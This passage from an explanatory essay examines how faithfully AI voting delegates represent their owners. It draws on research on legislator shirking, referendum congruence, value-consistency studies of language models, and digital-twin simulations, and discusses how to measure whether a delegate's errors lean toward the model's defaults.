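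Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the values the models favoured in dilemmas. When the researchers forced Llama 3.1 405B to pick one value from every pair, its stated ranking correlated with its choices at only about 0.2. When they let it answer "depends" or "equal preference" and dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. An interviewer could also let owners give these answers and leave them out of the profile, so that weak opinions aren't recorded as firm ones.

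Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, much as the Stanford software did with the students' views. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often made the match worse, including for the Claude models. The researchers cite earlier work that found prompts worked much better with three values than with six. However, they were testing the models' own values, and "privacy matters more than creativity" is a vaguer instruction than "vote against sales taxes".

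Having the model reason first may not help much. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the gap persisted when they reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the final output improved the match more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. This suggests comparing a delegate's vote with its owner's profile just before the vote is cast.

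People aren't a perfect benchmark either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that declared values only weakly matched choices, both in ten models and in 47 human participants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which found that models' judgements vary with the form of the question, makes a similar point. A designer should ask whether the model is less consistent than the person it represents.

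A model that has learned a person's survey answers may not be able to predict what she does. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans, using Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study. Adding each person's interview and survey answers to basic demographic facts raised accuracy on other survey questions from 60% to 73%. It didn't help with five economic games played for real money, in which people decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the added answers, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games two weeks later. These games differ from voting, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that predicts Nora's opinions also predicts her behavior.

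Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found a related problem when they used simulated people to reconstruct behavioural studies. The simulations could reproduce an experiment's average effect but gave little information about which individuals differed from it. A researcher may need only the average, but an owner needs her own delegate to be right. Suppose 60 of 100 owners favour a measure and 60 of their delegates vote yes, but the software assigned the yes votes at random. The total is correct, but only about 52 of the delegates match their owners (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

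### Whether conduct is the better guide

Given all this, there is a case for following what Nora does and ignoring what she says. Stating a preference commits her to nothing, and *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects evidence that people generally say they would pay more for things than they actually pay. When Nora votes, she has the real text in front of her, has probably heard the case against it, and has nobody to impress.

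But people's choices also reflect habit, ignorance and constraint. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make people's choices likely to depart from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and consequences spread over time. A ballot measure can easily meet all five. Measure H is complicated, Nora has seldom voted on zoning, both sides advertise, and the apartments would take years to build. If Nora votes no whenever she is unsure, her vote is close to a passive choice.

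Voting no when unsure is a sensible habit for someone without time to read 128 pages. But a delegate that learned from Nora's past votes could copy her caution even after reading every page, when the reason for it no longer applies.

Which record the delegate should trust depends on why Nora would vote no. If she has studied the map and doesn't want apartments on her street, her ballot is the better guide, even if she sounded more generous in her March interview. If she believed a false leaflet about her property tax, or was tired by the time she reached the ninth measure, the interview is probably closer to what she wants. Neither record contains the reason, so the delegate has to ask her.

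Robinson suggested to Grossmann that the truth about public opinion probably lies between polls and ballots, in "some sort of smart averaging of the two". For Nevada, a simple average of 86% and 50.4% would put support for background checks at about 68%. But Nora has only one vote, and it has to be yes or no. If her record is mixed, the most her delegate can do is treat her as uncertain, which would be useful in a negotiation but not in the voting booth.

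She might also decide in advance. Suppose she tells her delegate in March that she always gets nervous about new buildings just before an election, and that it should vote yes anyway. If the delegate obeyed, it would do exactly what she asked but fail any test that compared its vote with the ballot she would have cast in November.

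## How much elected representatives shirk, and how it is measured

Nora can compare her delegate's vote on Measure H with the vote she would have cast. Her state legislator is harder to check, because most of the bills he votes on never reach a ballot and his other constituents disagree with her about them. When economists began measuring shirking in the 1970s, they had no record of what voters wanted on each bill, so they estimated it from facts such as voters' incomes and jobs.

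### The residual test

The best-known version of this method comes from *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984), in which Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan studied how US senators voted in 1977 and 1978 on regulating coal strip mining. Bender and Lott explain how the method works in their review of the field, *Legislator voting and shirking* (1996).

Kalt and Zupan began with each senator's rating from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress on their votes. They then ran a regression to find the combination of state characteristics that best predicted the ratings:

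ratingᵢ = a + b·Cᵢ + rᵢ

Cᵢ stands for the characteristics of senator i's state. Studies of this kind typically use characteristics such as the share of workers in unions or the share of people living in cities. The regression estimates a and b, and rᵢ is the residual, the part of the rating that the state's characteristics don't predict. Kalt and Zupan treated the predicted rating (a + b·Cᵢ) as the ideology the voters wanted and the residual as the senator's own ideology.

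A second regression tests whether the residual helps to explain votes on a particular bill, k:

log-odds of a yes vote = c + d·Cᵢₖ + e·(predicted ratingᵢ) + g·rᵢ

Here Cᵢₖ covers the characteristics that matter for this bill. For a mining bill, these might include the number of coal workers in the state. If senators only follow their voters, the residual should add nothing, so g should be zero.

Suppose the rating predicted from a senator's state is 30, but her actual rating is 55, so her residual is 25. If she would otherwise be equally likely to vote yes or no, and g is 0.04, the residual raises her log-odds of voting yes by 25 × 0.04 = 1. Her chance of voting yes rises from 50% to 73%, and under this test, that increase is shirking.

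Kalt and Zupan found that the residual was a highly significant predictor of votes on strip mining. They concluded that senators were promoting their own idea of the public interest, a kind of consumption on the job. A senator gives up some job security to cast votes she enjoys, much as Jensen and Meckling's manager spends shareholders' money on a grander office.

If shirking is a form of consumption, senators should do less of it when the penalty is greater. Kalt and Zupan (1990), in *The Apparent Ideological Behavior of Legislators*, tested this by treating the size of each residual, whether positive or negative, as the amount of shirking. They related it to factors that should change the penalty, such as the time left until the next election. The effects were statistically significant, but Bender and Lott point out that some were the opposite of what was predicted. For example, senators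 with longer tenure appeared to shirk more as their next election approached. Effects in the predicted direction often changed voting by one percentage point or less.

### What else a residual can contain

A residual contains everything the regression left out, and the senator's ideology is only one possibility. Suppose two states have the same incomes and the same number of coal workers, but one has many more anglers who care about clean rivers. If the data don't cover fishing, that state's senators will get positive residuals for doing what their voters want. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to reduce this problem by measuring the characteristics of the people who had voted for each senator instead of those of the state's average resident. The apparent effect of ideology shrank but didn't disappear.

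The ratings are also calculated from votes, so the test partly uses votes to explain votes. Coates sets out this objection in *Legislative voting and the economic theory of politics*, and John Jackson and John Kingdon raised it earlier. An unmeasured influence that leads a senator to support one environmental bill probably also affected her votes on the bills used to calculate her rating. The test therefore exaggerates the effect of ideology and understates the effect of voters' economic interests. Leaving ideology out biases the estimates too, and Jackson and Kingdon concluded that nobody could estimate such models meaningfully.

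Another problem is that residuals in a regression like this always average zero, so the test can only compare senators with one another and would miss a lean they all share. If every senator were 20 points greener than her voters, the constant a would absorb the 20 points, and the test would classify some senators as too green and others as not green enough. A shared lean is the kind of error to expect from thousands of delegates running on one model.

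Coates also complains that this research treats legislators only as delegates and counts any use of their own judgement as shirking. Burke would have had a large residual on trade with Ireland, and so been counted as shirking, whether or not his judgement was right.

### Whose wishes count

The residual test also assumes that a senator's principal is the median voter of her state, the one with as many voters to the left as to the right. The usual justification is that a candidate who adopts the median voter's position can't lose to one who takes any other position.

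This is hard to reconcile with the fact that every state has two senators, who often disagree. In 1989, Robert Higgs used these disagreements to check how well senators represent their states without running a regression. On ten defence-related votes in 1987, a state's two senators voted on opposite sides in 173 of 465 cases, or 37%. Pairs from the same party split 19% of the time, and pairs from different parties 60%. Higgs argued that whenever two senators split, at least one is voting against the state's preference, so misrepresentation occurred at least 37% of the time. That figure counts pairs of senators. As a share of individual votes, the minimum is half as large, 173 of 930, or about 19%.

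But a senator may reasonably answer to the people who elected her. Bender and Lott cite research finding that significantly different coalitions had elected the two senators in 81% of states. Each of those senators could be faithful to her own supporters while voting against the other on every issue where their supporters disagree.

There may not even be a single position that the state wants. The median-voter argument works when people differ along one line, such as more or less spending. Once several issues are in play, majorities can go in circles. Suppose the three voters from the earlier example rank three packages of tax and housing policy:

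| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Ana and Chloe prefer package X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. Whichever package their legislator supports, two of the three would rather have another. No package is the majority's favourite, so it makes little sense to measure how far she has strayed from it.

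According to Bender and Lott, Brian Goff and Kevin Grier argued in 1993 that candidates in this situation choose from a range of positions that no rival position clearly dominates. The range should be wider where voters are more varied. Goff and Grier used the ideological spread among a state's House members as a rough measure of this variety, and found that states with more spread had senators who were further apart ideologically. This fits the idea that senators choose different positions within the range, but doesn't prove that either senator represents anyone well.

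*The Ideological Component of Senate Voting* (Fort, Hallagan and colleagues, 1993) added campaign contributions and constituents' interests in other states to the model. Bender and Lott report that the evidence of shirking then disappeared, but they warn that this evidence was so weak and inconsistent to begin with that adding almost any variable might have removed it.

However, defining a representative's principals too broadly would clear almost anyone of shirking. If donors count as constituents, a senator who votes in a mining company's favor after receiving its money is representing the company. An AI delegate's principal is much easier to identify, as long as the provider is not counted as a second one.

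### Legislators with nothing left to win

Economists can test for shirking without guessing what voters want by comparing a legislator's votes before and after she decides to leave office. If fear of defeat was making her vote as her constituents wanted, her votes should change after that decision.

John Lott, a co-author of the 1996 review, compared members of Congress who were retiring in 1977–78 with colleagues who weren't. He used ratings from six interest groups to see whether members' voting had changed since the previous Congress. In 199 of 216 regressions, retirement made no significant difference. The other 17 are weak evidence of an effect, since a standard 5% threshold would produce about 11 by chance, and the changes were at most a couple of percentage points. But members in their last term voted about 11% less often.

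Bender and Lott think this means that voters had already removed the members who disagreed with them, so those who remained kept voting for what they believed in. The opposite explanation is that members had always ignored their voters and had nothing to change. Bender and Lott reply that this would require almost no electoral competition, and they cite the fall in attendance as evidence that members responded when the penalty for shirking fell. They also cite a study in which senators who lost their seats had deviated from their constituents' interests by 1.27 percentage points. It seems doubtful that voters could detect such a small deviation, and Lott also co-wrote that study.

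In *Severing the Electoral Connection* (2000), Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders found the opposite, that departing members of the House did shirk ideologically. They used scores that place each member between −1 (very liberal) and +1 (very conservative) based on all their recorded votes. These scores aren't strictly comparable from one two-year Congress to the next. If the scale shifts a lot in a Congress with many retirements, retiring members will seem to have moved more than others.

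Carson, Crespin and colleagues (2004), in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress*, re-ran the analysis with Congress-specific fixed effects, which give each Congress its own baseline, and the result no longer held. Rothenberg and Sanders disputed this, using a model that kept the fixed effects but allowed the amount of random variation to differ. The dispute matters little because the original effect was very small.

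State term limits provide a cleaner test, since the law decides when a legislator must leave. In *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, who later founded Free Systems, used records of more than 6,000 state legislators over about thirty years, including 780,000 bills and 16 million roll-call votes. Legislators in their final term sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. The effect was larger where the ban on returning was permanent and where salaries were high, as we would expect if legislators had been working to keep their jobs.

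*Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger, 2024) found that legislators who no longer faced re-election worked less, but their positions on the liberal-conservative scale didn't change. In these studies, re-election affected how hard legislators worked far more than the positions they took.

### Sanction and selection

There are two main theories of how elections control politicians. In models developed by Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986), elections work as a sanction. A legislator behaves because voters will remove her if she doesn't. In a simple version, she follows her voters when

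G < p × V

where G is what voting her own way is worth to her, p is how much it raises her chance of losing the seat, and V is the value of keeping the seat. If G is $2,000 and V is $400,000, voters can keep her in line by raising her risk of defeat by just over half a percentage point. In her last term V is zero, so even a small G is enough to make her shirk.

The other theory is selection, as in Mansbridge's model. If a legislator already wants what her voters want, G is close to zero and she needs no threat. She may still skip more votes in her last term, because she can share her voters' opinions and still want more free time. The theory fits the last-term studies well. After reviewing the evidence, the political scientist James Fearon concluded in 1999 that voters see elections "much more as opportunities to select good types than as sanctions".

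The two methods can conflict. Suppose voters promise to re-elect any legislator who follows their wishes, and one does, but then a challenger appears who agrees with them more. Voters who care about the next term will choose the challenger and break their promise. A legislator who expects this has less reason to follow voters' wishes. Voters may also not carry out a threat to remove a legislator who ignored them if the alternative is worse.

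Schönenberger tried to measure sanction separately from selection by studying lame-duck sessions. In these sessions, held between a November election and the January start of a new Congress, defeated House members still vote. He compared members who narrowly lost with members of the same party who narrowly won. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups should be similar except that the losers no longer have voters to please.

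After losing, Democrats voted more liberally and Republicans more conservatively, by about 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1. They also missed more votes, by 4.5 percentage points, but this didn't explain the change in their positions. The change was larger among members who had been likely to lose. Schönenberger considered whether members were simply angry at the voters, but in that case those who lost unexpectedly should have reacted most.

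This is good evidence that the threat of defeat restrains some politicians, and it counts against the strongest versions of the selection theory. But it applies only to close races, and most politicians who retire or reach a term limit weren't in one. The effect is also modest. Freeing a narrowly defeated member from re-election moved her votes about 17% as far as replacing her with the challenger from the other party moved the seat's votes.

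### Comparing legislators' votes with referendums

Researchers using the residual test had to guess what voters wanted. Referendums record it directly, and 23 American states let citizens force one on a newly passed law by collecting enough signatures. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2025), John Matsusaka used 33 laws put to such referendums in 10 states between 2000 and 2022, on subjects from same-sex marriage to the name of a North Dakota university's mascot. He compared each legislator's vote on the law with the majority vote in that legislator's district.

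Across 4,192 votes, legislators sided with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Other studies have found that this agreement, called congruence, was 58% for a sample of US Senate votes and 79% for state legislators.

Matsusaka's figure is probably too low for legislation in general, because people seldom collect signatures against popular laws. Congruence was 80% on the laws voters upheld and 49% on those they repealed. The comparison also uses the referendum result as the true measure of public opinion, so a legislator who faithfully followed the polls could still be counted as voting against public opinion.

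Legislators' own ideology explained most of the difference between the votes that matched the district's view and those that didn't. Votes matched 93% of the time when the legislator's general leaning agreed with the district's view of a law, and 28% of the time when it didn't. Matsusaka also compared votes by the same legislator on different laws, to check that a few habitually unfaithful members weren't producing the gap, and it remained about as large.

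The table gives his estimates of how likely a legislator was to vote for a law, given the law's support in the district and the legislator's own leaning.

| Support in the district | Legislator opposed | Legislator neutral | Legislator in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 72% | 94% |

Voters do have some influence. When voter support for a law rises from 40% to 60%, a legislator who opposes it becomes 30 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Replacing her with someone who favours the law raises the chance of a yes vote by 58 points when support is at 40%, and by 44 points when support is at 60%.

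The usual sources of electoral pressure made little difference. Legislators who had barely won were more likely to cast a congruent vote than those who had won by 40 points, but by less than one percentage point. Congruence was 1.4 or 2.8 points lower in a legislator's final term under term limits, depending on the statistical model, and neither difference was statistically significant. The larger estimate has a margin of error of more than 8 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. Congruence was 17 points higher on laws that made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws it did not cover, but most of this difference disappeared when Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislator.

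Some legislators may have misjudged their districts. If this were the main reason they voted against majority opinion, they should rarely have done so where opinion was lopsided. But even in districts where the winning side got more than 70% of the vote, legislators who leaned the other way sided with the majority only 24% of the time. Alaska's legislators almost certainly knew what their constituents thought when they passed a law in 2000 allowing a form of wolf hunting that voters had banned by ballot initiative less than four years earlier. Voters rejected the law in 29 of the 40 House districts.

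The 66% figure is also more generous to legislators than it looks, because it measures agreement with a majority. Suppose every district splits 60 to 40. A legislator who sides with the majority matches 60% of her constituents, and one who sides with the minority matches 40%. The average constituent's match rate is then

0.66 × 60% + 0.34 × 40% = 53%

An AI delegate has only one person to match, so its match rate should be compared with about 53%, not 66%. Most of the shortfall from 100% isn't the legislator's fault, because even perfect congruence would give the average constituent a match rate of only 60%.

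### An agent that can't lose its seat

Under the sanction theory, an AI delegate is like a legislator in their last term. It has no seat to keep, so V is zero from its first vote. But American legislators mostly vote the same way in their last term as before, which suggests that fear of removal is not all that keeps representatives faithful. An agent that nobody can punish may therefore still be reliable if its leanings were right when its principal chose it. The drop in effort in a last term is also less of a worry, because an AI delegate has no use for free time.

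Selection works for legislators partly because their ideology rarely changes. The political scientist Keith Poole wrote that they "die in their ideological boots", and Bender and Lott cite evidence that ratings vary three to five times as much between members as over a single member's career. A senator's record therefore gives voters a good idea of what the senator will do next. An AI delegate's record stops being a good guide once the provider updates the model, so the owner would have to treat each new version as a new candidate.

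Voters who choose a like-minded representative can still be misrepresented. In Matsusaka's study, legislators shared their district's general ideology 88% of the time, judging by its presidential vote, and this was just as true when they voted against its wishes. Those votes mostly came when the district departed from its usual side, such as when a Republican district wanted a higher minimum wage. The district had followed its usual ideology in only 20% of them. An owner who picks a model because its defaults are close to her views should expect the same pattern. The model would represent her well on most issues, but not on those where she disagrees with people who otherwise think like her.

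Training can help where elections can't, because the owner can write her disagreements with her party into her preferences file. An interviewer building her profile should therefore ask fewer questions about issues where her answer is predictable from her party, and more about issues where she disagrees with it.

Owners can still punish the provider by cancelling their subscriptions, so its calculation resembles a legislator's. Suppose leaving a political lean in the delegate uncorrected saves the provider $1 per customer, and each customer is worth $100. Fixing the lean is worthwhile only if it would otherwise drive away more than one customer in a hundred. A legislator who votes against her district faces newspapers and a challenger with good reason to publicise the vote, yet the effect of that scrutiny on her behaviour is hard to find. A delegate has no opponent searching its record, so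 the provider has even less to fear unless the owner or an outside tester checks the delegate's votes.

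## How closely AI delegates match their owners' votes

The simplest check on a delegate is to have it vote on questions its owner has already answered and count how often the two agree. Hall's team did this with the Stanford students' thirty delegates, using ten shareholder proposals. The students had answered a survey on the same proposals without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. The delegates matched their owners 62% of the time on average. Random votes would have matched 50%, and Free Systems called the result "hardly impressive".

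Thirty delegates casting ten votes each at random would almost never match 62% of their owners' votes, so they weren't merely guessing. But this doesn't prove that the interviews helped, because a model with no profile might also do better than chance. If most students supported a proposal and the model voted yes by default, every delegate could vote yes and match most owners without using any information about them. Free Systems doesn't report a comparison with a model that had no profile.

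### The two perfect scores

Two delegates matched their owners on all ten votes. One belonged to a student who had asked Claude for ten questions she would find hard, which brought up subjects her earlier answers had missed. The other belonged to a student who had told Claude to argue with him. He answered only a handful of questions, but he had to defend his answers, and Claude periodically summarised what it had learned so he could react.

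Free Systems puts the odds of two perfect scores by coin toss at about 1 in 4,600. (That figure fits about 22 delegates. With all thirty, the odds are about 1 in 2,500.) But these delegates did better than coins on average, so it is fairer to ask how often two perfect scores would occur if every delegate had a 62% chance of getting each vote right. The chance that a given delegate gets all ten is then

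0.62¹⁰ = 0.008

and at least two of thirty would manage it about 2.6% of the time, or in one class out of 38. That is still unlikely, so some delegates were probably better than others.

The difference may come from the students themselves, though. Someone who opposes nearly every shareholder proposal is easy to predict after any interview. Each student also chose their own method, and Free Systems gives no scores for the other students, such as the one who wrote detailed rules for five questions. Only a test that randomly assigned methods to students could show whether hard questions and arguments work better.

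The average could be low because the delegates ran on a small model without fine-tuning. The students also found that they had no settled view on many issues, which could be another cause. Sometimes Claude put into words a principle that felt right to them, and at other times they felt they were letting it think for them.

### Why an adviser is easier to copy

Hall got a much better match when he built his bot to imitate the proxy adviser ISS. According to Free Systems, he gave Claude Sonnet 4 instructions based on ISS's principles, such as accountable boards and pay tied to performance, then compared its recommendations with ISS's on 35 real proposals. With the right instructions, the bot agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them, but small changes in wording noticeably changed the agreement rate.

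ISS is an unusually easy owner to represent because it writes down its policies and applies them to thousands of proposals a year, whereas a student may never have thought about deforestation reports. Hall also collected ISS's votes from public sources, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

He also seems to have tried several wordings on the same 35 proposals, which makes 90% a best case. Someone who tries enough prompts will find one that fits a short list of votes partly by luck. A stricter test would choose the wording on one set of proposals and score it on another. Nora can't search for the best prompt on Measure H because she has no answer of her own to compare with the delegate's, and a delegate is most useful to her on questions she hasn't answered yet.

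Still, the ISS result suggests that a model can apply clear principles fairly reliably. If so, the students' delegates probably lost more accuracy from incomplete profiles and unsettled opinions than from misunderstanding shareholder proposals.

### Predicting people from a few facts

Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo ran one of the first tests of this kind in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilian volunteers had made between pairs of policies, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising state companies. They fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on the choices of the other half.

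The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and three others predicted between 69% and 70%. All four did better than the Stanford delegates, which scored 62%, even though the models were given only facts such as each new volunteer's age, education, location and political orientation, and none of that person's choices. This is probably partly because political orientation predicts whether a Brazilian prefers Lula's policies or Bolsonaro's better than it predicts an American student's choice on a shareholder proposal.

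A model working this way would predict the same votes for two conservative women of the same age, town and education, so it is more an informed stereotype than a delegate. All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates. When the researchers swapped the order of the two policies, some models chose the same policy in fewer than 70% of cases.

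All of these models are long out of date. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), reprints the test without adding newer models.

### Allowing for owners who change their minds

A delegate can't match its owner perfectly if the owner would answer the same question differently a week later. Park and colleagues measured how consistently people answer in a study of 1,052 Americans. Each participant spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again, and their two answers matched 79.5% of the time.

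The researchers therefore judged their simulations against that figure. The first version of the study, in 2024, became known for an accuracy of 85%, but as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this wasn't a raw match rate. It was

normalised accuracy = match rate / person's own consistency

The current version reports the raw figures. The table adds the normalised ones.

| How the answers were predicted | Match rate | Normalised accuracy |
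|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Dividing by consistency is fair to the model, but it also makes weak methods look good. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without representing anyone in particular. A more informative measure is how far a simulation gets from that baseline towards people's own consistency:

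(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

By this measure, the best simulation covers two-thirds of the distance, and the one that knows only demographic facts covers about 5%.

A person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a delegate's accuracy either. In the earlier example of conflicting considerations, Nora said yes to new housing 78% of the time and gave the same answer in two interviews 66% of the time. A delegate that always voted yes for her would match 78% of her answers. Its normalised accuracy would be 119%, because it would match her answers more often than she matches her own.

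Hall's team asked its students only once, so nobody knows how much of the 38% mismatch between delegates and students came from students who would have voted differently if asked again. If the students were about as consistent as Park's participants, the delegates' normalised accuracy would be 78%, compared with 63% for flipping a coin.

### How much a detailed profile adds

Two recent projects got sharply different results when they tested digital twins, which are models given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would.

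*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes digital twins made by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and demographics. The researchers ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects from hiring algorithms to politics, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

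Their main score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's own. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

| Information about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
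|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from their owners' 500 answers were almost no closer to them than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The twins' answers correlated with their owners' at only 0.20, which means they account for about 4% of the variation between people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable, both of which are common on a ballot.

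The closeness score may, however, understate how accurately the twins would vote. Peng and colleagues give an example in which one person's true answer is 2 out of 7 and another's is 4. Predictions from demographic facts are 3 for both people, while predictions from full profiles are 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so both methods get the same closeness score. But if anyone above 3.5 votes yes, the demographic predictions get the second person's vote wrong, while the full profiles get both votes right.

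Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from detailed information, a rise from 60% to 73%. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the choice of questions probably matters more. Park's simulations used survey answers and a broad interview about a person's life and views to predict other survey answers. Park estimated that the interview contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng's twins often had to use a personality test to predict an opinion about something new.

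A ballot delegate's owner has probably told it something useful about her views on a familiar subject such as abortion, but for a water district's bond it may have only her age, her party and her general attitude to taxes.

Even a short interview can help. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the match rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the improvement over using demographic facts. But the remaining text came from throughout the two-hour interview, so this result favours a short interview that covers many subjects over one that covers a single subject.

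Training on other people's answers raised accuracy a little further. Qwen3.5-27B, a downloadable model, matched 69.0% of answers when it had a person's interview and survey answers. That rose to 75.2% after Park and colleagues also fine-tuned it on other participants' answers to the questions it was tested on. A provider with millions of customers could likewise train on the first votes cast on a measure, but the remaining customers' delegates would then partly reflect those early votes.

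Both projects carefully measured people's own answers, but Park, Liang and Bernstein, three of the Stanford study's authors, later co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study before founding the company and revised the paper afterwards.

### Two delegates with the same match rate

A match rate shows how often a delegate votes differently from its owner, but not in which direction. Suppose a tester evaluates delegates A and B on the same 100 past votes by their owner. The owner voted the way the model would by default on 60 of them and differently on the other 40.

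| | Errors on the 60 votes where owner and default agree | Errors on the 40 votes where they differ | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate A | 15 | 10 | 75% |
| Delegate B | 1 | 24 | 75% |

Delegate A gets a quarter of the votes wrong, whether or not its owner agrees with the default. Delegate B gets almost every vote right when its owner agrees with the default, but gets 60% wrong when she disagrees.

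This difference can decide an election. Take a measure on which 40% of owners hold the default view, and give every owner the same type of delegate. The default view then gets

A: 0.4 × 45/60 + 0.6 × 10/40 = 0.30 + 0.15 = 45%

B: 0.4 × 59/60 + 0.6 × 24/40 = 0.39 + 0.36 = 75%

The default view loses, as it should, when the delegates are A-type, but it wins by three to one when they are B-type, even though the provider could truthfully advertise the same match rate for both types.

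The residual test for senators offers a way to tell them apart. It asked whether a senator's own ideology helped to predict her votes after allowing for her voters' interests. For a delegate, the question is whether the model's default helps to predict its votes after allowing for the owner's:

log-odds of a yes vote = c + d·(owner's vote) + g·(model default)

If g is zero, the delegate's mistakes don't lean towards the default. For A and B, a simple table gives the answer, assuming each errs equally often in both directions.

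| Owner's vote | Model default | Chance that A votes yes | Chance that B votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 75% | 98% |
| yes | no | 75% | 40% |
| no | yes | 25% | 60% |
| no | no | 25% | 2% |

Delegate B's vote depends more on the model's default than on its owner's vote. Changing the default from no to yes raises B's chance of voting yes by 58 percentage points, whatever the owner thinks, while changing the owner's vote raises it by 38. Changing the default has no effect on delegate A.

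The test works better for AI delegates than for senators because a tester can ask the owner how she would vote and check how the model votes without her profile, instead of inferring both from a state's incomes and jobs. The tester can also detect a lean that every delegate shares, which the Senate version would miss.

To compare delegates with trustees, Fulay and colleagues asked each model whether a policy would benefit society as a whole. A model might give a different default answer if asked to vote for an owner it knew nothing about, and that answer is closer to what a delegate relies on when its owner's profile doesn't cover an issue.

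Mistakes in the owner's answers can also make her delegate appear to lean towards the default when it doesn't. Suppose she supports a measure but misreads the question and ticks no, while both her delegate and the default vote yes. The test counts the delegate's correct vote as a lean towards the default. Asking her the same questions twice, as Park and colleagues did, would show how often she makes such mistakes.

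### Which way the errors lean

The digital-twin projects include partial versions of this test. On average, Peng's twins differed from the model's own answers by 0.175 of the scale and from their owners' answers by 0.252, a pattern that resembles delegate B. People's answers also vary more at random than a model's, so some of the gap would exist even without a lean.

Park and colleagues found the opposite once the model had enough information. They compared their simulations of 200 people with answers from the same model when it knew nothing about the person:

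| Information about the person | Agreement with the generic answer | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

A thin profile therefore produced a delegate similar to delegate B, and a full profile produced one closer to delegate A. This is good evidence that better profiles reduce the default's influence as well as the number of errors.

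The remaining errors had almost no partisan lean. On 92 survey questions related to ideology, simulations with full profiles were on average 0.01 standard deviations more conservative than the people they represented. This is reassuring for owners who worry that a model will default to left-wing views.

But an average over 92 questions can hide errors on each of them. The simulations' average answer to a question was off by about 0.16 standard deviations in one direction or the other. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this would be an error of 8 percentage points. Peng's twins were off by 0.35 standard deviations, or about 18 points. If delegates overstate support for a housing measure by 8 points and understate support for a school bond by 8 points, the errors cancel in the average, but both results can be wrong if the votes are close.

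The twins' errors in Peng's study also followed patterns that matter for politics. Their answers showed more support than their owners' for paying taxes to improve healthcare for everyone and for regulating companies' fees. The twins were most accurate for people with moderate views, higher incomes and more education. Pew Research Center says that in studies of AI survey answers, including its own, models represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understated how much people disagree.

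Fuller profiles also seem to narrow the gap in accuracy between ideological groups. In Park's study, the gap between the best and worst represented groups was 7.9 points with demographic facts and 5.2 with interviews and survey answers. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered the questions themselves.

### Whether errors cancel out in a group

In a large electorate, such as one with 10,000 owners, delegates' errors usually don't change the result if they are equally common on both sides. If delegates vote wrongly a quarter of the time, a majority of 60 to 40 shrinks to 55 to 45 but still wins.

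A small committee lacks this protection. If 25 owners split 15 to 10, their delegates will split about 14 to 11 on average, and random errors will reverse the result about 28% of the time. An error rate that is harmless in a state referendum could be unacceptable on a school board or in a small DAO.

In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Some of the voting rules gave more influence to people who had lost earlier rounds. When voters were absent, this balancing broke down, and some voters went longer without a result they liked.

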